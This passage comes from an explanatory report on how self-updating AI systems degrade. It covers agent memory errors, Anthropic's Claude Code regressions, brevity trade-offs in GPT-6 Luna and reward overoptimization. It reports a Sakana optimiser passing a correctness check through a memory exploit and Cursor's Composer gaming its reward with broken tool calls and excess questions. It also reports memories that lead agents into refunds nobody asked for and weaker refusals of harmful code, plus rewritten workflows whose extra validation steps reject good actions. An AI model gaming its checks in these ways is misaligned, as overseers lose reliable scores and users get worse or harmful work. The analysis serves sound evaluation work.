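Storing both rules and records did worse than storing records alone in seven of the nine settings. The exceptions were Gemma on WebShop and Gemma on ScienceWorld. On ScienceWorld, storing both also beat Anti-Persistence for Gemma. Llama, the weakest of the three models when none had a memory, lost the most from stored rules. Perhaps stronger models write better rules or are better at ignoring bad ones, but the experiment did not test this.

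Llama's result on ScienceWorld is also an example of a silent error. With records and rules, it succeeded on only 7% of tasks and averaged about 1.2 model calls per task, compared with 5.3 for records alone. It was probably giving up almost immediately. An operator who watched only the cost per task would have seen an improvement.

These results show that stored rules often hurt performance, but they don't show that errors in old rules led to errors in new ones. Rules might also hurt by taking up space, since every design had the same limit on how much memory it could put in the prompt. To look for such inherited errors, Wang and colleagues traced each rule back to the older rules that were in the prompt when the agent made the records the new rule was based on. They flagged a rule if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than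 on other tasks. In most of the six settings examined, rules descended from a flagged rule were flagged more often, by as much as 55 percentage points.

This evidence shows only a correlation. If some tasks are hard, both the rules the agent retrieves for them and the rules it derives from those attempts will look bad, even if all the rules are sound. The paper also omits group sizes and describes the method behind its error bars as unavailable. So error reproduction plausibly explains part of the damage, but nobody has yet shown how much.

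A smaller experiment tested the immediate effect of a wrong rule. On 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 23% without any skills, 40% with useful skills and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. Compared with having no skills, it completed five more tasks with the useful skills and one fewer with the wrong ones. The skills stayed fixed throughout, so the experiment could not measure any damage that builds up over repeated updates.

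### Forgetting old tasks

A memory can also get worse even when every entry is correct. If the shop's customers spend December asking about gift wrapping, a memory with limited space fills up with gift-wrapping cases and may lose its notes on returns.

*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that kept a "cheatsheet" of notes on solving maths problems. The agent first took notes on one subject, such as number theory, then updated them while working on geometry. The model's weights did not change. Across three initial subjects and two models, average accuracy on the initial subject fell from 83.9% to 81.6%. Each of the six combinations had 200 test problems, so the drop amounts to an average of about five more wrong answers per combination. The experiment used a single random seed, so a repeat could give a noticeably different figure.

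Limited space has a similar effect on skills. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues gave an agent room for 30 skills and had it work through algebra, geometry and number theory in turn. When it ran out of room, it deleted the skills it had used least. Algebra skills get little use during geometry, so the agent can lose them even though they still work. A second version merged similar skills to save space and protected those with a good track record. With GPT-4o mini, this version finished with 84.4% on algebra, compared with 82.6% for the version without protection.

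Some memory systems delete records on the same principle. Xiong and colleagues tested a policy that deletes whatever the agent has rarely or never retrieved in the last 200 or 300 tasks. It made memories much smaller and usually lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. They also tested deletion on a changing workload, but the tasks moved from one group to the next and never went back, so the test could not show whether the agent could still handle the first group. A shop that gets most of its return questions in January, for example, would need to test its agent on them in June to check that it can still answer them after months of deletions.

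Yu and colleagues had a model rewrite an agent's workflow, meaning its instructions and the order of its steps. The agent handled customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies. After the model rewrote the workflow to cope with complex requests, the agent solved 41.8% of simple ones. It solved 52.8% when the model also had a list of behaviours to preserve. Without the list, the rewrites kept adding validation steps, which sometimes rejected good actions. The list helped, but because both workflows had been rewritten, the comparison doesn't show how much either had lost since the original.

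### Successes that reward shortcuts

A record marked "success" may contain a mistake that the score does not reflect. *Your Agent May Misevolve*, by Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), describes an agent that starts offering refunds to customers who have not asked for them, because its memory links refunds to high ratings. In a medical example, the agent's memory contains past conversations in which reassurance and breathing exercises were well received, and the agent then gives the same advice to someone who has been shot.

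To measure how often this happens, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each one gave an agent a history of actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. The team tested seven models and had both a language model and a person judge the answers. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had scored well at the expense of the customer or the business. Because the researchers wrote a tempting shortcut into the histories, the figure shows what models do with such a memory, but not how often real memories contain a shortcut.

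Memory can also weaken an agent's refusals even when nobody has planted anything harmful in it. Shao and colleagues ran a coding agent through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and let it write down strategies that had worked. The agent then refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without the strategies in its prompt, but only 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. An operator who scored the agent only on software repairs would miss this. The comparison does not show whether the advice itself weakened the refusals or whether any long text about completing coding tasks would have had the same effect.

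Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for such failures, *MemEvoBench*. It has 108 question cases on subjects such as health, money and food safety, and 83 cases in which the agent uses tools such as email. Each case begins with a memory that mixes correct and misleading entries. A misleading entry might say that a medicine relieves headaches but omit who should not take it. The agent then handles three related requests, and the system saves each response to memory. In half of the conditions, a simulated user also praises risky shortcuts and complains about cautious answers.

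Most of the harm was present from the start. Qwen3-235B gave unsafe answers to 76.9% of the questions in the first round, and without feedback the rate was the same in the third. Biased feedback raised the third-round rate to 83.1%. For six of the models, it added 2 to 9 percentage points to that rate. Loops had a larger effect on tasks with tools. Over three rounds, DeepSeek-V3.2's unsafe rate rose from 73.5% to 94.0% with biased feedback, and from 75.9% to 84.3% without it. Part of each rise may have come from harder requests, since the requests also changed between rounds. Comparing the same round with and without feedback avoids that problem.

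Telling the agent to be careful helped only partly. For Qwen3-235B on questions with biased feedback, safety instructions reduced the third-round rate from 83.1% to 53.7%, and adding a tool for correcting memory entries reduced it to 26.9%. On tasks with tools, the rate fell only from 90.4% to 85.5% with the instructions and to 81.7% with the correction tool added.

### Deciding what to keep

The simplest way to stop faulty rules from accumulating is to discard an agent's guidance after each task. Wang and colleagues compared agents that did this with agents that stored their guidance. Discarding was better in all four settings where they compared the two. With discarding, Llama scored 54.7% instead of 26.7% on ALFWorld, and Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 96.0% instead of 92.7%. Anti-Persistence, which writes fresh guidance for many tasks, averaged 9.3 model calls per task across the nine settings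 in the table, compared with 9.5 for records only. It used fewer calls in four settings and more in five. These counts don't measure the length of each call, and a call that writes guidance may have to include several complete records.

An agent that discards its rules also loses the good ones. A mistake caused by temporary guidance still remains in the task record and can carry over into later guidance. Anti-Persistence therefore removes one route for errors but doesn't prevent the copying that Xiong and colleagues measured.

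Selective saving targets that copying, but its results depend on the judge's accuracy. Xiong and colleagues showed this even more clearly when they let the agents delete records that had led to poor results. Accuracy on network attacks rose from 63.3% to 67.7% when known right answers served as the judge, but fell from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model did, because the model sometimes threw out good examples. A score based on customer ratings would be worse still for the refund assistant, because it would systematically favor saving the wrong answers. The shop would have to check each conversation against its returns policy before saving it, or test a new rule on separate tasks first.

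Approval doesn't make a rule useful either. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5, a stronger model, screen the skills that an agent wanted to store for WebShop. For an agent that stored only rules, this raised the success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when they gave the approved skills to an agent that used Anti-Persistence, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Pruning rules later was no more reliable. AutoRefine, a method that regularly deletes the worst-performing fifth of its rules, beat plain rule storage in only two of the nine settings. It also retrieves and writes rules differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pruning.

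Protecting proven memories counters forgetting. In the maths experiment, it brought average accuracy on the older subjects back from 81.6% to 83.3%, close to the original 83.9%. But protected entries take up space that new ones could use. A more serious problem is that false rules could become entrenched. A memory became protected when the agent repeatedly judged that it had worked, so a false rule that kept passing the agent's own checks would become harder to remove each time.

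Agents still tend to do better with a memory than without one. Without a memory, the three models that Wang and colleagues tested averaged about 41%, well below every memory design in their table. Only one of the 36 individual results with memory, Llama on ScienceWorld with both records and rules, was worse than the same model's result without it. A useful memory can be small. With known right answers as the judge, the health-records agent did better with 248 carefully chosen records (42.9%) than with 1,012 (38.9%).

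A sensible starting point for the refund assistant would be to check its records against the written policy and to write its guidance fresh each time. The shop should protect a case about sale returns only after a person has confirmed the answer. It should also log which records and rules were in the prompt for every conversation. If the 30-day rule turns up again, those logs are the only reliable way to find the conversations it influenced.

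## Optimising for speed and brevity without losing quality

The Llama agent that failed nearly all its science experiments looked excellent when judged only on cost, because it made so few model calls. Speed, answer length and cost tend to improve whenever a system does less, whether or not the work it skips was needed. They are also easy to measure, since a timer gives an exact figure as soon as each answer arrives and the savings appear on the next bill. Quality takes longer to measure because someone has to mark the answer, and two markers may disagree.

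Suppose the refund shop tries a version of its assistant that cuts the average response time from eight seconds to seven. Individual response times typically differ from the average by about four seconds. The shop times 200 answers from each version and finds that the saving is two and a half times the standard error, the typical difference that chance alone would produce, which is fairly convincing. It then marks the same answers and finds that accuracy has fallen from 90% to 87%. This is slightly less than one standard error, so it looks like noise. To detect a fall of this size reliably, the shop would have to mark well over a thousand answers per version.

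The fall in accuracy could still cost the shop far more than it saves. If the faster version saves half a cent per answer and each wrong answer costs $5 to correct, one extra error in every 1,000 answers cancels the saving. Three extra errors in every 100 would cost thirty times as much as the shop saves.

AI companies have the same incentive. OpenAI made ChatGPT's answers more concise in March 2026, and the analyst Holger Mueller pointed out that this would also save the company money (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Shorter answers use fewer tokens, the pieces of words that a model processes.

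### Three changes to Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for about six weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes meant to save time or tokens.

| Change | In force | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly lower quality, much shorter waits |
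| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Passed code reviews and automated tests |
| Word limit added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | No regressions in several weeks of testing |

People at Anthropic made all three changes, and no automatic loop selected them. Claude Code still counts as an adaptive system here, because its settings and instructions kept changing in response to how people used it.

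Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts. Anthropic had set Claude Code's default to high in February, and some users complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Medium effort was much faster on most tasks and did only slightly worse in Anthropic's tests, so the company made it the default. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people left it on medium. Customers told Anthropic they would rather start with higher quality and choose lower effort themselves for simple tasks, and the company reversed the change. Without that feedback, Anthropic could easily have assumed that people who stayed on medium were satisfied with it.

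InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's internal tests caught none of the three problems. That is too harsh for this problem, because the tests had shown a loss of quality and Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it.

The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it with each request, so that the model can see why it made each edit. To avoid reprocessing the same text each time, Anthropic caches a processed copy and deletes it after a period of inactivity. Resuming an old session therefore means processing the conversation again. In an extreme case that InfoQ reports from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, a user with 900,000 tokens of conversation takes an hour's break, and the next message alone would use a significant part of their allowance. Anthropic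 therefore planned to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, and to keep all reasoning from then on.

Instead, the program cleared the model's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. If the model produced one block of reasoning per request, then by the tenth request after the break it should have had ten blocks to look back on, one from before the break and nine new ones. It had only the latest. The model's edits stayed in the conversation without the reasons for them, so it kept building on work without a record of its purpose. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step was lost. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The fault ended with the session, but any bad code it caused could remain in the user's project.

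The bug also undid the saving. Because the program kept removing reasoning, later requests no longer matched the cached copy, and the model had to process the text again. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. A chart of cache misses in resumed sessions might therefore have exposed the fault early, even though it measures cost rather than quality.

The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It misbehaved only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. Afterwards, it gave its AI code reviewer the faulty code, along with related code for context. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. One result on a bug Anthropic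 already knew about is weak evidence of how many others such a reviewer would catch.

The third change came with the release of Opus 4.7, which writes more than its predecessor. Anthropic says the extra text helps on hard problems but uses more tokens. The company added a line to the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no regressions.

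While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one, a method called ablation. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the word limit. The postmortem doesn't name the evaluation or specify whether the 3% is a relative drop or percentage points. InfoQ describes the result as a 3% drop in quality, which is a broader claim than one evaluation supports. The ablation shows why it helps to test a prompt change separately from a new model. Users had never seen Opus 4.7 without the limit, so they had nothing to compare it with.

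Users were the first to notice the problem. The changes affected different people at different times, so the complaints didn't match, and Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing them from the usual variation in feedback. It quickly established that the systems serving the model were working properly, unlike in 2025, when serving bugs had degraded Claude's answers. The company credits users who sent specific reports or posted examples that its engineers could reproduce.

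Stella Laurenzo made one of the most detailed complaints after analysing 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ reports that she found Claude had moved from researching code before changing it towards editing first. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't confirm everything in her audit, but the symptoms she described fit it. Operators can also use her method to measure from logs how often an agent reads a file before editing it, without having to grade the results. A user quoted by InfoQ adds that people can correct a weaker answer in conversation, whereas in an automated pipeline the damage may surface only several tasks later.

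Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to have more staff use the public version of Claude Code. It has also promised longer trials and a gradual rollout for changes that might reduce intelligence. It has not yet published evidence on how well these measures work.

### An optimiser that exploited its test

An automatic optimiser tries many more changes than a team of people can, and it may find a fault in the test itself. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, February 2025) presented a system from the start-up Sakana AI that speeds up CUDA kernels, the small programs that do an AI model's arithmetic on Nvidia chips. A language model translates an operation from PyTorch, a widely used programming library, into a kernel. A test then checks the kernel's output and speed, and the search builds on the best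 candidates. This was a research system without users, but a service that automatically tunes its own prompts for speed would use the same kind of loop.

Sakana claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch, according to the Hackster article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). People on X began testing the code within days. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* reports that one of them measured a threefold slowdown, and that Lucas Beyer of OpenAI blamed a subtle bug in Sakana's code.

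Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a "memory exploit" in the evaluation code, which let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The system could also exploit other weaknesses in the benchmark tasks. In the statement reproduced on the page *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana apologised, said that it had closed many of the loopholes, and promised to revise the paper and its results. It didn't say how many of the reported speed-ups were false.

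*KernelBench v0.1*, an update by Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab to a benchmark for such kernels, describes how a trick of this kind can work. The kernel does nothing, and the test looks for its output in reused memory. If the correct answer from an earlier calculation is still there, the kernel passes. Sakana's exploit may have been similar. Clearing the memory before each run would prevent this particular trick. The lab also found kernels that called existing library functions instead of doing the work themselves, and programs that contained a new kernel but never used it.

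A search can find a loophole even if few candidates exploit it. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits the test. A search through 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and a search through 3,000 has a 95% chance. If a kernel that does nothing passes the test, it will beat every kernel that does the work, because it takes almost no time, and the search will build on it. Real improvements in speed have a limit, because the chip can do only so many operations per second. If a task needs 10 billion operations and the chip can do 50 trillion a second, the task takes at least 0.2 milliseconds. A result of 0.02 milliseconds means the kernel has skipped some of the work or the timer is wrong.

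*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) studies this problem across thousands of runs with three leading models. It evaluates the agents' code on a separate set of realistic tasks to show when a better score on the quick test brought no real improvement or even did harm. Anthropic's word limit passed its first tests because they were too narrow. A broader set was enough to reveal the problem, but an automatic search must also be unable to see the final test or change the code that runs it.

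### Shorter answers with more errors

A company can also measure a loss and release the change anyway. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model that ChatGPT's free and Go plans use. According to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, OpenAI wanted more concise answers and less flattery. Plus and Pro subscribers get the updated model only after reaching their message limit for the main model.

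OpenAI published its test results in an addendum to the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists the addendum, and Infobae (2026) reports its findings. The new version did worse than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures of factual error, but better than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. OpenAI showed the sizes of these differences only in a chart, but it gave figures for its health tests.

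| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

Answers became about 12% shorter, and all five scores fell. The addendum gives a standard error of about 0.97 points for the new version's result on MentalHealthBench. If the old version's standard error was similar, the drop of about three points is roughly 2.2 times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The main HealthBench score already takes length into account, so its fall probably isn't just a penalty for saying less.

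These results don't prove that brevity caused the errors, because the update was also meant to reduce flattery, and retraining a model for one purpose can change other behaviour. Shorter answers don't have to be less accurate. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that, on questions about finance, medicine and law, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers contained a factual error about 68% less often than GPT-5.5 Instant's. Android Authority (2026) reports that the same update limited unnecessary information. But Sol and GPT-5.5 Instant were different models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of brevity either.

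OpenAI found the loss in GPT-6 Luna in its own tests and published the results, so it was a disclosed trade-off rather than a silent error. The benefits are harder to judge because, according to the website Mixed, cited by Infobae, OpenAI's release note gave no example conversations or comparative results for the reduction in flattery. Disclosure in a technical addendum does little to help someone on the free plan who asks a health question and sees only a shorter answer.

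### Setting a quality floor

A quality floor is the lowest score on a quality test that a version may have and still be eligible for release. The shop would first reject every version below the floor, then choose the fastest of those left. This is safer than combining speed and quality in one score, which allows a large gain in speed to make up for any loss of quality. Suppose the shop has three versions:

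- Version A is 90% accurate and takes ten seconds.
- Version B is 89% accurate and takes six seconds.
- Version C is 70% accurate and takes one second.

If the shop subtracts four points for each second, the scores are 50, 65 and 66, so the version that gets 30% of its answers wrong scores highest. If the shop required at least 88% accuracy, it would choose version B.

The shop should set the floor before it sees the results, because a large saving makes it tempting to call a loss of quality small. It also has to choose a baseline. The October update of GPT-6 Luna would have passed a floor set at the August model's level of factual error, but not one set at the level of the 7 October version. Tying the floor to a frozen baseline stops small losses from adding up over several releases. The shop can raise the floor when a better version has proved itself, but should lower it only by explicit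 decision, with the reason recorded.

The floor has to apply to the tasks where the extra time or text is useful. Most customers ask easy questions, and a version that thinks less may still answer those perfectly well. In this invented example, reduced effort affects only the hard ones:

| Tasks | Share of all tasks | Correct at full effort | Correct at reduced effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 97% | 97% |
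| Hard | 20% | 60% | 45% |
| All | 100% | 89.6% | 86.6% |

Overall accuracy falls by three points, which is too small a drop to distinguish from chance with 200 mixed tasks. On 200 hard tasks, accuracy falls by 15 points, or about three standard errors. The shop can therefore learn much more from the same amount of marking by testing on hard tasks.

GPT-6 Luna's results show some of this pattern. Its score on HealthBench Hard fell by 4.4 points, or 16% of its earlier value, while its score on the main test fell by half as many points, or 4%. However, the smallest drop was on HealthBench Professional, so a test that sounds demanding isn't necessarily sensitive to the change. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, reports that in Sakana's experiments, models trained to reason at length could solve the hardest kernel tasks. This hints at the same pattern, although loopholes in the test weaken the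 evidence.

To find suitable tasks, the shop can run its frozen baseline several times at high and low effort and look for tasks on which high effort succeeds more often. Some of these differences will be due to luck, so it should measure the size of the effect on fresh runs. It should also set a separate minimum score for easy questions, in case a faster version starts getting those wrong.

Some changes made for speed or brevity take effect only in particular circumstances, which the test has to recreate. Testing Anthropic's change to idle sessions required leaving a session for more than an hour, resuming it and continuing for several turns. Testing a word limit requires tasks that need a long answer, such as a return with several items, some of them on sale. The shop should test the exact version that customers will get and make one change at a time.

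Floors can conflict. A version that flatters users less may make more factual errors, as the update to GPT-6 Luna did, and a strict floor on accuracy would block it even if the reduced flattery was valuable. The developers could try to separate the two changes and release only the useful one. If they can't, someone has to decide which quality matters more.

The shop can maintain a quality floor while varying the effort spent on each question. It could use low effort for questions about opening hours and high effort for disputed returns, provided it also tests how well the assistant tells them apart. Otherwise, a disputed return that looks like a simple question would get the quick answer.

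## Optimising for user reactions and evaluation scores

A quality floor is useful only while the score behind it measures quality. The refund shop might optimise that score directly by keeping whichever version customers rate highest or whichever does best on a test. Either score is a sensible guide at first, since correct and polite answers usually score higher than wrong and rude ones. But the shop then selects for anything that raises the score, including things unrelated to quality. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

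### Why score and quality separate

Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus a random error, and that the two vary by the same amount. An answer that scores two points above average is then expected to be one point better than average, with the other point due to error. Choosing higher-scoring answers therefore improves quality by only half as much as it raises the score. If errors always behaved this way, even strong selection would never lower quality on average.

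Optimising for predicted ratings does harm only when the predictions stop matching quality. Suppose a shop's customers rated its assistant's answers, and the longer answers were usually the better ones. A model trained to predict those ratings will learn to score longer answers higher. If the shop optimises the assistant against that model for long enough, the assistant will write answers longer than any that customers rated. The predicted rating will keep rising even though the extra length makes the answers worse and only wastes customers' time.

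*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how these effects combine. Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers replaced people with a large "gold" reward model (a model that scores answers). It picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained much smaller proxy models to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and checked how the gold model scored them.

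They did this in two ways. In best-of-*n*, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-*n*, the gold score followed this curve:

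gold score = *d* × (α − β*d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised answers have moved from the original ones. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The number α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

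The table applies it to the shop with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25. It also assumes that the proxy score rises at a constant rate, 1.2 for every unit of *d*, because the real proxy scores rose in roughly a straight line.

| Answers to choose from | *d* | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 2.41 | 1.00 |
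| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 3.44 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

Quality peaks where the slope of the curve, α − 2β*d*, is zero, which is at *d* = α/2β = 2, or about 150 answers. The best of 60,000 answers is hardly better than the best of four, although its proxy score is four times as high. The proxy column doesn't show where the peak is, so someone at the shop would have to find it by checking samples of the chosen answers against the returns policy at several values of *n*.

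A worse proxy makes quality peak much earlier. If β doubles to 0.5, quality peaks at *d* = 1, so the shop should stop at about six answers, and it gains half as much quality. With reinforcement learning, the term β*d* becomes β ln *d*, so the curve turns down more gradually. Reinforcement learning also used much more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for a similar change in score, so the right KL limit for one method may be wrong for the other.

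One of the paper's examples is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. From ten answers, the proxy picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a remark about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge but a much lower gold score. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge. Scores on a single question therefore don't always follow the average curve, and the gold model makes mistakes too.

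Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than guessing. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but in these experiments the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

Fresh labels should also help. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, each with a newly trained proxy, would add β*d* ln *k* to the gold score if every round behaved like the first. They didn't test this prediction, and it assumes the labels are correct. So new ratings wouldn't help the refund shop, whose customers like a false answer. The curves leave out this kind of error because they treated the gold model as correct by definition in the experiment.

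### How much optimisation the data can support

Training methods that learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse. So even when a developer knows that the score overvalues a feature, adjusting for it may not be enough.

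In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) examined how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. More optimisation therefore increases the achievable gain until *K* reaches log *M*, after which it risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

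The dependence on *M* arises because, in the paper's model, each answer's quality is an independent draw from a bell curve and comparisons carry information only about the answers in them. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and the best of 2*M* draws is at most about √(2 ln 2*M*) standard deviations above average. That limit is 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by little more than a third. These figures are for the most favourable case, in which every answer is relevant to every question.

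To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They measured the highest gold score each proxy could reach on 128 new prompts when choosing from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. In the main test, a curve based on √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. But a curve based on log *M* explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √log *M* when the smallest proxy was trained on noisy labels. The results are therefore strong evidence of steeply diminishing returns, but the exact formula is less certain.

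For the shop, ten times as many ratings would allow the KL divergence to grow by ln 10, or about 2.3. With best-of-*n*, that means choosing from at most about ten times as many answers. The shop would still have to find its own peak by checking answers, because the formula doesn't give the starting point. The theory also assumes that whoever picks the pairs for comparison knows nothing about the answers' quality, but in an adaptive AI system, earlier ratings shape the answers that customers rate next. Aouad and colleagues leave this case and tests on human preferences to future work.

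### Training on users every five hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions while they work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. Composer normally learns from simulated programming tasks, which its developers wanted to resemble real use. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) calls a close match between simulated tasks and real use part of its main insight. Developers can simulate a computer very realistically, but a user is much harder to simulate. Training on live use avoids simulating either.

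Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from conversations with the current version. Cursor converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and runs the new version through its test suites. If they show no significant regressions, Cursor releases the new version to users. The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor keeps it short partly so that the training data come from the same model it is updating, or nearly the same. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would make it easier to optimise a behaviour past the point where it helps.

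In A/B tests, which compare versions by giving them to different users at the same time, the method improved Composer 1.5. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error and don't specify whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points. Edits can also stay in the code because nobody has noticed their faults.

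Composer also learned to exploit the reward rules at least twice. The first case involved tool calls, the commands a model sends to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to send invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

For example, suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 1 point, and Composer has a 20% chance of succeeding at a task. Trying then earns an average of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points. A broken call earned 0 because Cursor discarded the example. Training therefore discouraged failed attempts but not broken calls, so some of the probability of failed attempts could shift to broken calls. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also loses 1 point, trying has the higher average score.

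The other case involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of making a risky edit, and it learned to do this. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function never began to favour editing again, however many questions Composer asked, and editing rates fell steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised, though Jackson and colleagues don't say what it changed.

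Both loopholes let the model influence which of its attempts received a score. The police records had a similar gap, because officers could not record crimes in neighbourhoods they never visited. Cursor's gap was easier to close because broken calls were logged, so the company could score them once it understood the problem.

### Whether real users prevent cheating

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step from collecting data to calculating rewards can contain a loophole. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users react badly because they want their work done. They therefore see each attempted hack as a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition.

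The reward may not capture what users want. People who received broken tool calls were probably annoyed, but Cursor's rule discarded those examples, so their annoyance could not affect training. Cursor says it discovered the excess of questions through monitoring. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that live use produces many measurements besides the reward, and that a company that watches them has a better chance of noticing a hack than one that sees only a benchmark score.

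The account is also Cursor's own and covers only the hacks it found, so it would omit any that did not affect its charts. Most users currently react within an hour of an edit, so training cannot penalise a flaw that surfaces a week later. Cursor expects feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work.

The pace also makes a frozen baseline more important. A five-hour cycle allows up to 33 new versions a week. If each scored 0.1 points lower than the last, a drop far too small to count as a significant regression, the week's losses would add up to more than three points.

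### When a few users are easy to please

Even when real users are demanding on average, an AI system may still be able to cheat, because its reward adds together the reactions of very different people. Suppose a chatbot gives advice to 1,000 people. Of these, 980 approve of good advice 90% of the time and of harmful encouragement 10% of the time. The other 20 approve of good advice only 20% of the time and of harmful encouragement 90% of the time.

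| What the chatbot does | Approvals from the 980 | Approvals from the 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 882 | 4 | 886 |
| Encourages everyone | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Encourages only the 20 | 882 | 18 | 900 |

Encouraging everyone would sharply lower the score, so a chatbot that can't tell the groups apart scores best by giving good advice. One that can tell them apart gains 14 approvals by treating the 20 differently. This raises the approval rate from 88.6% to 90%, which looks like a modest success. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none from the harmed group.

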